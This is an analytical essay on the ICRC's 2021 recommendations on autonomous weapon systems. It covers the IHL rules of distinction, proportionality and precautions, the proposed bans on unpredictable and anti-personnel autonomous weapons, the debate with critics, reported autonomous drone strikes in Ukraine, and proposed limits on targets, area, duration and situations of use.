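# The ICRC's position on autonomous weapon systems and its 2021 recommendations

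## What does the ICRC mean by an autonomous weapon, and how did it come to ask for a treaty?

On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its position on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The ICRC (2021) recommended that states adopt new legally binding rules to prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and to restrict all others.

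### The organisation and its standing

The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation, founded in Geneva in 1863, that assists and protects the victims of armed conflict. It also promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. IHL consists of treaties, above all the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and of customary rules that bind states even without a treaty. The ICRC publishes interpretations of this law and helps to prepare new rules, including bans on particular weapons.

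The ICRC cannot make law, but it can help prepare new law. *Strengthening compliance with international humanitarian law* (2015), a resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, a periodic meeting between states and the Red Cross movement, assigns the primary responsibility for developing IHL to states. The ICRC (2011) reported to the Conference that the 1995 meeting had asked it to study how the availability of arms affects civilians. It finished the study in 1999, concluded that easy access to weapons makes violations more likely, and then pressed for tighter control of arms transfers. States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

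Governments and military lawyers take the ICRC's readings of existing law seriously but are willing to reject them. In 2009, after five years of work with some 50 legal experts, the ICRC published guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities. Critics disputed several parts of it, including the ICRC's view that force against a lawful human target must not exceed what is necessary in the circumstances. They argued that existing law contains no such limit. The ICRC's legal argument about autonomous weapons is likewise an expert opinion open to challenge.

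### Weapons that fire themselves

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. The technology can be simple and need not include artificial intelligence. The weapon's sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper the ICRC first published in October 2025, gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A profile describes a class of things, so nobody has picked out the particular vehicle that will match it. The test in the ICRC's 2021 paper is therefore whether a person chooses the specific target.

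One example is the close-range gun that defends a warship against missiles. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, the gun fires at whatever approaches with the characteristics of an attacking missile. The crew does not choose the particular missile and cannot know in advance when it will come. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, attack enemy radars in a similar way. Mines are the crudest example. The target profile of a pressure-triggered mine is little more than a certain weight, so a child may set it off as well as a soldier.

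A remotely controlled armed drone falls outside the definition because its operator picks the target and triggers the strike. So does a weapon that only navigates by itself, or that stays locked on to a target a person has already designated. The ICRC deals separately with decision-support software, which helps commanders make their own decisions. Sentry guns at certain borders and military bases already select human targets autonomously, but as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a remote operator still had to authorise each use of force. A software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could remove that step and bring the guns within the definition.

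Some participants in the debate find this definition too broad. They would keep the word "autonomous" for the most worrying systems and call the rest "highly automated". They have a point, because a term that covers both a mine and a self-organising swarm of drones does not show which weapons are the problem. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) answered that many experts see no clear technical line between the two groups, and that both raise the same legal and ethical questions. It added that a broad definition includes weapons that armed forces already use, whose operating limits offer evidence of what keeps such systems under control. These answers hold up as long as nobody reads the definition as a list of weapons to ban. The 2021 recommendations, for example, would leave ship defences lawful within limits.

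States have been looking for a common definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group was set up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the wording in the group's latest draft report as "workable and principled".

### The rules that apply to every attack

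IHL has no general rules written for autonomous weapons, but its ordinary rules on attacks apply to them. Most of those rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, and the ICRC also regards them as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian truck can therefore become a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, and stop being one once they get out.

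IHL also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. A related rule altogether bans weapons that would be indiscriminate in their normal or expected use.

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if it is disproportionate. The attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and must not go ahead if the harm would be excessive. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, based on what they could foresee.

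The rule of precautions also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to call off or halt an attack once they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

Finally, nobody may attack a person who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. A soldier who is a lawful target can gain this protection within seconds.

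### Judging every strike at activation

The ICRC's legal argument is about who has to apply these rules, and at what point that person can still do so.

The ICRC's argument begins with the claim that the duties under IHL fall on human beings. States and armed groups can act only through people, and Additional Protocol I expressly requires several precautions of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 2016 the ICRC wrote that such obligations "cannot be transferred to a machine". If that is right, the question is whether a weapon's user can meet their obligations under IHL, because the weapon itself has none.

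A soldier who guides a missile on to a truck has a particular truck in view at a particular time. The user of an autonomous weapon knows the target profile, the area and the period of operation, but not what will match the profile, exactly when or where, or who will be nearby. The rules above depend on such facts, including whether a truck is carrying troops at that moment, how many civilians are beside it and whether a soldier is raising his hands.

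Once activated, the weapon needs no further human decision, so any judgement on which its lawfulness depends must be made beforehand. The ICRC concludes that commanders and other users must assess, when they activate the weapon, whether every strike it might make would be lawful. The assessment must cover anyone or anything that may trigger a strike throughout the area and period of operation, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. Having a supervisor who can switch the weapon off helps users meet their duty to cancel an attack, but does not excuse a careless activation.

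How hard this is depends on the setting. On the high seas, far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, very little except an incoming missile will match a missile's profile, and the missile will not become a civilian object on its way. It is harder in a land battle. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech presenting the new position, ICRC president Peter Maurer described a sensor that responds to civilian buses because they resemble soldiers' transport vehicles, so that the weapon strikes all buses over a wide area. In the ICRC's analysis, if a user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, activating it would be an indiscriminate attack. Users can judge all possible strikes only if strict constraints keep them few, which is why the ICRC proposes limits on targets, time, area and situations of use.

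This reasoning depends on when an attack begins and what counts as a single attack, and both are contested. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether offensive or defensive. Under that definition, it is unclear whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation or only when a person or object triggers the weapon. It is also unclear whether a weapon that strikes ten times has carried out ten attacks or one. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ, but argues that each engagement of a specific person or object is a separate attack that begins at activation.

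It gives two reasons. The first is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. The second is that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already applies several rules on attacks when someone lays the mine, rather than when it explodes. The first reason will not persuade anyone who doubts that a human must assess each strike. The second is better evidence, since states agreed to those rules, although they wrote them for one family of weapons. Much of the duty would remain even if the attack began only when the weapon found its target, because the person who activated it would still have planned that attack, and nobody else would be deciding anything when it started.

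Several states, among them France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that the military advantage of an attack must be assessed from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If this view were applied loosely to a weapon that searches for targets for days, a commander could justify a strike that achieved little and killed civilians by pointing to other, more useful strikes. The ICRC accepts the view for strikes that belong together, for example when loitering munitions destroy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. But it insists that the whole attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and that unrelated strikes must each be justified separately.

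Supporters of autonomous weapons object more broadly that machines might comply with IHL better than people do. Soldiers grieve for dead comrades and fear for their own lives, and the ICRC itself conceded in 2011 that their record of respect for IHL is far from perfect. In its 2021 position paper, the ICRC replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a person uses the weapon in both cases and the difference is whether they choose the specific target. That is fair, but it does not so easily support the ICRC's further claim that autonomous weapons always make the difficulties worse. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, a person who has to approve each shot might be too slow to protect anyone. The claim is much stronger for weapons that search for vehicles or people among civilians.

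### From the first warning to the call for a treaty

*International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012) contains the speeches that Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's president, and Philip Spoerri, its director for international law, gave at San Remo in September 2011. Kellenberger distinguished "automated" weapons, such as sentry guns and certain anti-vehicle mines, from "autonomous" ones, which could learn or adapt to changing circumstances and which no one had yet fielded. He thought a truly autonomous weapon would need artificial intelligence capable of implementing IHL, and that building it might prove impossible. In its report to the International Conference in October 2011, the ICRC made the same distinction and asked who would be responsible for a war crime committed with such a weapon. Spoerri had already suggested at San Remo that some human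 being always switches the robot on, and that this person and their side in the conflict are responsible. His remark is close to the ICRC's later argument from activation, while Kellenberger's worry about what a machine could do gradually became less prominent.

States began to discuss the subject in the CCW in 2014, and there the ICRC proposed the broader definition, based on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to the CCW meeting that April, the ICRC said it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium", and that its thinking continued to evolve. The ICRC dates its call for internationally agreed limits to the same year, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2016) it referred to that call as already made. It favoured an approach in which states would work out how much human control IHL and ethics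 require, rather than first define a class of problematic weapons. States would also strengthen their national reviews of new weapons.

Over the next four years the ICRC worked on what such control would involve. Its April 2018 report on ethics concluded that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity in decisions to use force could have far-reaching consequences, "perhaps precluding" anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a passage the ICRC quoted again in 2021. In June 2018 it consulted independent experts on robotics and artificial intelligence. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on that consultation, distinguished reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon may rarely fail and still leave its user unable to foresee what it will do in a given street. The ICRC doubted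 that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

In November 2019, the ICRC had still not asked for a treaty. In a statement that month, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), it asked states whether weapons designed to use force against persons were acceptable at all, and whether limits should come through policies, standards or binding rules.

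In June 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a joint report on the practical elements of human control. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, summarised it in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. The report called for a combination of controls on the weapon (its targets, its area and time of operation, and a means of deactivation), on the environment (for instance, keeping civilians out), and on how users supervise the weapon and intervene. A month later, in a commentary on principles adopted by the GGE, the ICRC proposed similar general types of limit. The ICRC says that until then it had left open whether these limits should become new law, policy standards or shared practices.

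In May 2021 the ICRC settled that question by recommending binding law. It also recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, both of which it had already voiced doubts about. For the remaining autonomous weapons, it proposed largely the same limits as in its 2020 commentary, but as legal obligations. It still supported political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria as complements to a treaty.

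Maurer attributed the change to trends in technology and military interest. Armed forces were using autonomous weapons in narrow circumstances, usually far from civilians, but were becoming interested in using them against a wider range of targets, over larger areas, for longer periods and even in cities. He saw a risk that human control over life-and-death decisions would gradually erode. He argued that new rules were needed to clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and to supplement it, above all on ethical questions. Diplomacy also affected the timing, since the ICRC saw states' views converging during 2020 and a CCW review conference was due at the end of 2021.

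As far as the ICRC knew, nobody was then using anti-personnel autonomous weapons other than landmines, and Maurer did not point to any particular incident. Instead, he cited cases in which states had acted preventively, including their renunciation of exploding bullets in 1868 and the ban on blinding lasers more than a century later. He left states to decide whether to adopt new rules and what those rules should contain, and he told the diplomats that the recommendations would need to be developed further.

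## Which autonomous weapons does the ICRC want banned, and why?

The ICRC proposed two bans in 2021. The first, on unpredictable autonomous weapons, applies a customary rule that already binds every state. The second, on autonomous weapons that target people, would go further than existing law, and the ICRC defends it on ethical as well as legal grounds.

### Unpredictable weapons

All autonomous weapons are unpredictable to some degree, because the user does not choose the specific target. The ICRC therefore set a threshold in 2021, when it recommended prohibiting weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

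The ICRC's test for banning unpredictable autonomous weapons comes from the customary rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. That rule requires that users be able to direct a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects, so they must have a fair idea of what it will hit. If they cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger an autonomous weapon, they can do neither, and in 2025 the ICRC likened using such a weapon to blind firing. They also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for a violation.

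The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains draft treaty wording from March 2024 that would require a user to be able to explain how the weapon will function, in particular what will trigger it. This goes beyond the customary rule, which concerns only directing a weapon and limiting its effects. The wording leaves unclear whether the user must also be able to explain why something triggers the weapon. Suppose a neural network picks out tanks correctly in thousands of varied trials, so its effects are predictable, but no engineer can tell which features it relies on. The network might pass if it is enough to know that tanks set the weapon off and tractors do not, but a good deal of machine learning would fail if the user must also know why.

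Machine learning is the ICRC's main worry here. When a system is a "black box", neither the lawyers who review it before adoption nor the commander who uses it can reasonably determine whether it is lawful. The problem is worse if the weapon continues to learn after activation, because its targeting criteria may change and it may strike in circumstances its user didn't foresee. The ICRC holds that states must repeat their legal review whenever a weapon's way of selecting targets changes, which they can't do while the weapon is operating. Drones that coordinate in a swarm may also show "emergent" behaviour. A commander could predict this behaviour only as probabilities, which would depend on conditions the designers had anticipated. The ICRC concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

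That conclusion is too broad if it rests on probability alone, since artillery shells scatter too. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review* that defends autonomous weapons against several of the ICRC's arguments, points out that random variation makes prediction harder but not impossible. The standard it proposes is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission". A swarm with known error rates could meet that standard. The ICRC's argument is much stronger for a swarm whose range of behaviour has not been established by testing.

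The words "designed or used" cover two situations, which the ICRC separated in 2025. A ban on design would apply to a weapon that is too unpredictable for its normal or expected uses. A ban on use would apply when a commander uses an otherwise acceptable weapon in a setting where it would be too unpredictable. A weapon built to recognise troop carriers might be predictable in an empty desert but not in a town full of civilian vehicles. To stay within the law, users would need to know how its sensors work, whether darkness or bad weather impairs them and how an enemy might deceive them. The ICRC compares this with guided bombs, where a commander has to know whether a bomb follows satellite signals or a laser beam to judge how jamming or smoke will affect it.

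The ICRC accepts that these weapons are already illegal, at least those that are indiscriminate by nature. It still wants a treaty because states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and a treaty would give them a common answer instead of leaving the matter to each state's own reviewers. The 2024 draft would also prohibit developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring such weapons, which goes beyond the customary rule against using them.

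*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the principle of distinction is about attacks, not weapons. This is only partly right, because Additional Protocol I also mentions weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective, as the article acknowledges. But the article holds that no existing or near-future autonomous weapon deserves a blanket ban on this ground. If so, the ban on design would cover very few weapons for now, and most of the restrictions would come from the ban on use.

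Critics can also object that "sufficiently" is too vague to apply. It sets no failure rate or number of trials, so a manufacturer and a sceptic could disagree about the same test results. The ICRC's answer is that users must be able to predict the weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", so that they can judge whether they can direct it at a military objective and limit what it does. The ICRC's 2024 draft drops "sufficiently". Under that draft, a user must be able, in any normal or expected circumstances, to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, and to predict and limit its effects as IHL requires. The 2025 paper uses "sufficiently" again. The word is no vaguer than "excessive" or "feasible", which military lawyers already apply without a formula, but it would leave states a lot of room to approve their own weapons.

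### The legal case against targeting people

The second ban would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". The ICRC thinks that users must judge at activation whether every possible strike would be lawful. They may manage this for enemy tanks, which stay military objectives from one hour to the next, but whether a person can lawfully be attacked depends on what they are doing, and sometimes on why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would register the same scene whether he was stealing for personal gain, which leaves him protected from attack, or to help the other side, which removes that protection for as long as he is taking part in hostilities.

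Surrender is also hard to recognise. There is no agreed way to do it, and states differ over the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States as a request to talk. The ICRC describes a soldier who lays down his weapon to raise his hands, and another who is about to shoulder his weapon and fire. Their movements could look alike in sensor data. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy line to get medical care. Any of this can happen within seconds, after the last human decision. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. That risk does not show that every use would be illegal, so the ICRC needs a new rule.

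*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law requires less than the ICRC suggests. Additional Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the person surrendering must make that intention clear, and the attacker doesn't have to infer it. Machines can recognise dropped rifles and raised hands, and according to the article some existing platforms already do. With the wounded, attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them, and a pilot isn't expected to notice what an infantryman sees in a trench. Where fighters wear no uniform, a machine could err on the side of caution and treat everyone as a civilian until they use a weapon.

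These are good replies to the claim that no machine could do the job. They are less convincing on ambiguous cases, such as a civilian lookout with a telephone, where the article recommends treating the person as a civilian. A weapon that held its fire in all such cases would be easier to defend legally but also easier for an enemy to exploit, and armies would be tempted to loosen its settings.

The article's hardest case for the ICRC's position is a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and the target is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone, which recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would mistake a few mops and telephones for guns and kill three to five civilians. The article concludes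 that the attacker would have to use the drone, because IHL requires feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm.

The article and the ICRC disagree about what counts as an attack. The article treats the building as the object of a single attack and the dead cleaners as incidental losses. The ICRC counts each engagement of a specific person as a separate attack, so a commander who expects the drone to pick out cleaners is launching attacks that will be directed at civilians. In this invented example, the ICRC's ban would lead to more deaths. But the example leaves out a drone whose operator chooses each target, which is the alternative the ICRC says autonomous weapons should be compared with.

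Umbrello and Wood argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that autonomous weapons could also spare more soldiers than the law is usually thought to protect. They start from the rule that a person "in the power of an adverse Party" is hors de combat, or out of the fight. If a column of tanks meets foot soldiers who have only rifles and no radio, the soldiers cannot harm the tanks or anyone else, so they are arguably hors de combat even though they have not surrendered. If infantry accompany the tanks, the same soldiers can inflict casualties and are lawful targets. By this reasoning, an armed drone that passes over an isolated company on its way to another target would have to leave the company alone, and holding fire would put no crew at risk.

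Umbrello and Wood admit that their reading is open to dispute, since armies lawfully attack defenceless soldiers far from the front. Their conclusion also gives the ICRC some support. If a soldier's status depends on who else is nearby and what each side can do to the other, no fixed set of categories can define it. They argue that commanders must keep control over how the weapons choose targets.

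Heller (2023) thinks that the technical difficulty is temporary and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. This forecast does not establish that any present weapon is good enough, but it does show that arguments based on the limits of sensors may weaken as sensors improve.

The ICRC also points to the IHL rule against denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It argues that weapons unable to recognise surrender or incapacity might break this rule, particularly when used in swarms or on a large scale, because they could be expected to keep striking people who were already out of the fight. It adds that this depends on the circumstances. Artillery cannot recognise surrender either, but a barrage stops when the gunners stop firing, while a swarm might keep searching for anyone still alive.

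In August 2026 the ICRC also pointed to dangers outside war. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at whoever matches a profile would be unlikely to meet that standard. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire or modify the weapons. Much of this is true of any cheap armed drone, but autonomy adds to the danger because one person could attack many people without an operator for each drone or a radio link that defenders could jam.

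### Death by algorithm

The ICRC argues on ethical grounds that only human beings have moral agency and responsibility, however sophisticated a weapon may be, and that killing someone responsibly requires a person to deliberate about it. It uses the term "death by algorithm" for killings in which a sensor reading triggers the strike, because nobody then deliberates or recognizes the victim's dignity. Such a strike also removes the possibility of mercy, since people sometimes decide not to shoot even when the law would let them.

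The ICRC connects this ethical argument to IHL through the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, and presents the clause as support for a new prohibition. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect civilians and combatants where no treaty rule applies. Supporters of autonomous weapons could fairly ask who decides what the public conscience requires.

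The ICRC's ethical and legal arguments are in some tension. In its legal analysis, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to attack. A critic could reply that the commander who activates the weapon has therefore deliberated, and that no algorithm decides who dies. The ICRC's best answer is that the commander has decided about a class of people, not about the individual who matches the profile. An officer who shells a trench does not know the individual soldiers in it either, though he does choose that trench at that moment, so the difference between the two cases is real but one of degree.

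A harder objection is that autonomous weapons aimed at tanks and warships also kill the people on board. If a weapon recognises a tank by its shape and heat, it kills the crew on the basis of a target profile, as a weapon that recognises soldiers would. Nobody deliberates about the crew, yet the ICRC would let states keep such weapons within limits. The ICRC acknowledged the difficulty in a note to its 2021 paper, quoting its joint report with SIPRI, which said that ethical concerns could also arise over inhabited military aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The ICRC's 2018 ethics report had gone further and suggested that the danger to human life might limit the use of autonomous weapons against objects as well.

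This objection would succeed if dignity were the only ground for the ban, since the crew's dignity matters as much as that of infantry. The line is easier to defend with the legal argument added, because a tank's status as a target is much more stable than a person's, and its profile is less likely to match a civilian or someone who is surrendering. But a crew can also surrender or abandon a vehicle. The ICRC's boundary is a compromise that protects the people whose status is hardest to judge and lets armies keep a class of weapon they already use.

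### Precedents and paragraph 35 bis

The law of war has often drawn a similar line between people and objects. The closest precedent that the ICRC cites is the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. States first tried restrictions, in a CCW protocol of 1980 and a stricter version in 1996 covering matters such as fencing, monitoring and how long mines stay active. Most states then decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them, but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions likewise exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target "object".

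The mine ban followed long experience of the harm mines do. The ICRC looks to two of the cases Maurer cited, exploding bullets and blinding lasers, as precedents for banning a weapon in advance. It considers these bans the most successful because no army had to give up a weapon it already relied on. Some military powers, by contrast, would not renounce mines before their potential adversaries did.

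The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging example but not a very close one. States banned these weapons because of the particular injury they cause, and armies could still use lasers against equipment. Autonomous weapons seem to offer much larger advantages, so states have more to lose by giving them up. The ICRC lists the advantages that supporters claim, including faster attacks, larger numbers and the ability to keep operating when the enemy jams communications.

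The ICRC also took the wording of its latest proposal from the mine ban. In August 2026 it asked the GGE to insert a "paragraph 35 bis" into its draft report, which contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The paragraph would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The ICRC first proposed these phrases in its 2024 draft.

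In 2021 the test was whether a weapon applied force against persons. A manufacturer could have argued that its drone attacked a trench and not the soldiers in it, while a critic could have argued that a weapon aimed at a troop carrier was aimed at the troops. Under paragraph 35 bis, the test is what triggers the weapon. The drone would be banned if soldiers triggered it, whatever its stated purpose, and a weapon triggered only by the troop carrier would not be. This makes the rule easier to apply and largely settles the status of crewed vehicles, but it does not answer the ethical objection about their crews.

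The proposal also covers fewer activities. The 2024 draft would have prohibited developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using these weapons, but paragraph 35 bis mentions only development and use. Leaving out transfer fits awkwardly with the ICRC's warning about proliferation in the same paper, since transfer is how weapons spread.

### Has anyone used such a weapon?

The case for acting in advance depends on the claim that armies do not yet use autonomous weapons, other than mines, against people. When the ICRC made this claim in 2021, it was already open to question. Two months earlier, a UN panel of experts on Libya had reported that drones or autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunted down retreating fighters. The panel did not make clear whether any drone had selected people by itself, and commentators have disputed its account ever since. In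 its 2025 paper, the ICRC cited the panel's report only in a footnote about military trends and still said that autonomous weapons were currently used against objects rather than people.

Stronger evidence emerged in June 2026. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises a report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that there were ten drones and at least two deaths. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described weapons that had no connection to an operator and would kill everything they found in a chosen area. If his description is accurate, these are the kind of weapons the ICRC wants banned, and there is no sign that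 they could recognise a surrender.

The account is plausible but thinly documented. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that there was no footage of the strikes. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and investigators inferred from what they found that the autonomous drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones. Small Wars Journal treats the episode as unconfirmed, while Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents it as fact.

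In a better-documented attack, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage and no link to an operator. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer of a kind sold to hobbyists. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). This bears out the ICRC's concern about how easily such weapons could spread.

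But this was not an anti-personnel weapon in the ICRC's sense. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall and exploded. Paragraph 35 bis would not have covered it, because the drone's target profile represented an object. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the campaign group Article 36, had argued for a ban on targeting people but warned that a ban alone would not be enough. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, only limits on which objects such weapons may attack, and where, would have applied.

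By late 2026, there was one credible but unconfirmed report of an autonomous weapon used against people, and no good evidence of regular use. In August, the ICRC was still writing about what might happen "if" states developed such weapons, which was out of date if the Ukrainian report is true. A ban could still come before armies depend on these weapons, but it would no longer come as early as the ban on blinding lasers did, and it might meet the same reluctance that has held back the ban on mines.

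## How would the remaining autonomous weapons be restricted?

Weapons that attack objects, like the drone in Zaporizhzhia, fall outside the ban on anti-personnel weapons, and many are predictable enough to fall outside the ban on unpredictable weapons too. In 2021 the ICRC proposed four kinds of limit for weapons outside both bans: on the types of target; on the duration, area and scale of use; on the situations of use; and on how people supervise the weapon and intervene. All four are meant to help the user judge, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make.

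### Which objects the weapon may attack

The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars, fighter jets and warships. Under IHL, objects that are not military in themselves can also be military objectives because of their location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a bridge because enemy forces may be about to cross it, and a hotel because troops may be sleeping in it.

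This limit protects the judgement, required by the principle of distinction, of whether the object that triggers the weapon will be a military objective when the strike comes. A warship will probably still be one in three hours, but a hotel occupied by troops will not be if they leave. To know that the enemy plans to use a building, a commander has to work out the enemy's intentions, which heat and radar signatures don't reveal. If there is doubt about an object that civilians normally use, Additional Protocol I presumes that it is civilian.

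Objects that are military by nature also tend to look different from civilian ones. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine with a utility truck taken over by soldiers. A weapon that responds to the submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that targets the trucks may well strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

The contrast makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because there are fewer look-alikes at sea than on a road. A purpose-built army truck would fall in between. Destroying the object must also bring a definite military advantage, and destroying a wrecked tank brings none. But the ICRC claims only that the risk is lower for objects that are military by nature, which is hard to dispute.

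Armies mostly keep to this limit already, since they use autonomous weapons mainly against incoming projectiles, radars and warships. The limit is therefore workable for the weapons they have had so far, but they may not accept it for the wider range of targets they are now interested in.

The limit would hinder a military most against an enemy with little military equipment. If an armed group carries its fighters in ordinary pickups, an autonomous weapon could lawfully attack almost nothing. A drone operator could still identify and strike the pickups, but somebody would have to look at each one first.

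### How long, how far and how often

The limits on duration, area and scale mainly protect the judgement about proportionality. Both the civilian harm expected from a strike and its military advantage depend on when and where it happens. The ICRC also counts indirect harm that the attacker could reasonably foresee, wherever and whenever it occurs, such as a hospital shutting down because a strike damaged a power line. The military advantage of destroying a radar may be great before an air raid and very small after it. The longer a weapon operates and the larger its area, the more likely it is that something will change after activation. Most existing autonomous weapons operate autonomously only for short periods, and many are fixed in place.

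An invented example shows how limits on area and time reduce wrong strikes. Suppose a weapon searches for and strikes military trucks over 10 square kilometres for 3 hours. In each square kilometre, two civilian trucks an hour enter its view, and each has a 2% chance of matching the target profile. The weapon will observe 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 civilian trucks, so the expected number of wrong strikes is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 70%. Over 1 square kilometre and half an hour, the weapon will observe only one civilian truck, and the expected number of wrong strikes falls to 0.02, or one in every fifty such missions on average.

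But sixty of the small missions would cover as much ground and time as the large one, and would produce the same 1.2 wrong strikes. Smaller missions save lives only if someone checks the situation before each activation and holds back when, say, a line of refugees is approaching. The calculation leaves out those checks, as well as how many military trucks the weapon destroys, how many people are in each civilian truck and who is standing near the real targets. It also assumes that traffic is steady and that the 2% error rate is known. Rain might raise that rate for every truck at once, or the enemy might deceive the sensors.

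A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm from mistakes even if the estimated error rate is badly wrong. A weapon that may strike only twice before a person reauthorises it can destroy at most two civilian trucks by mistake, provided each strike hits only one. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the GGE's last session, Norway defends such a cap as a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

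The ICRC supported the cap at the same session, but it has not proposed any numbers. It pointed out that the draft sets no maximum area or duration. China still found the references to scale, duration and area too restrictive, arguing that different battles call for different ways of complying with IHL. That is a good reason not to set the same time limit for a ship at sea and a drone over a town, but no one was proposing a uniform limit.

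### Keeping the weapons away from civilians

The limit on situations of use would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects. This protects the judgements about both distinction and proportionality, because in such places no civilian bus can trigger a weapon and a strike on a tank cannot kill bystanders. Armed forces use most autonomous weapons in such places, or keep civilians out with barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones. The ICRC considers cities particularly difficult, because soldiers and civilians mix there and damage to essential infrastructure can cause harm far beyond the target.

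This is the most demanding of the limits. It goes further than existing law, which does not forbid every attack near civilians. In the invented example, it would rule out the small mission as well as the large one, because civilian trucks use the area.

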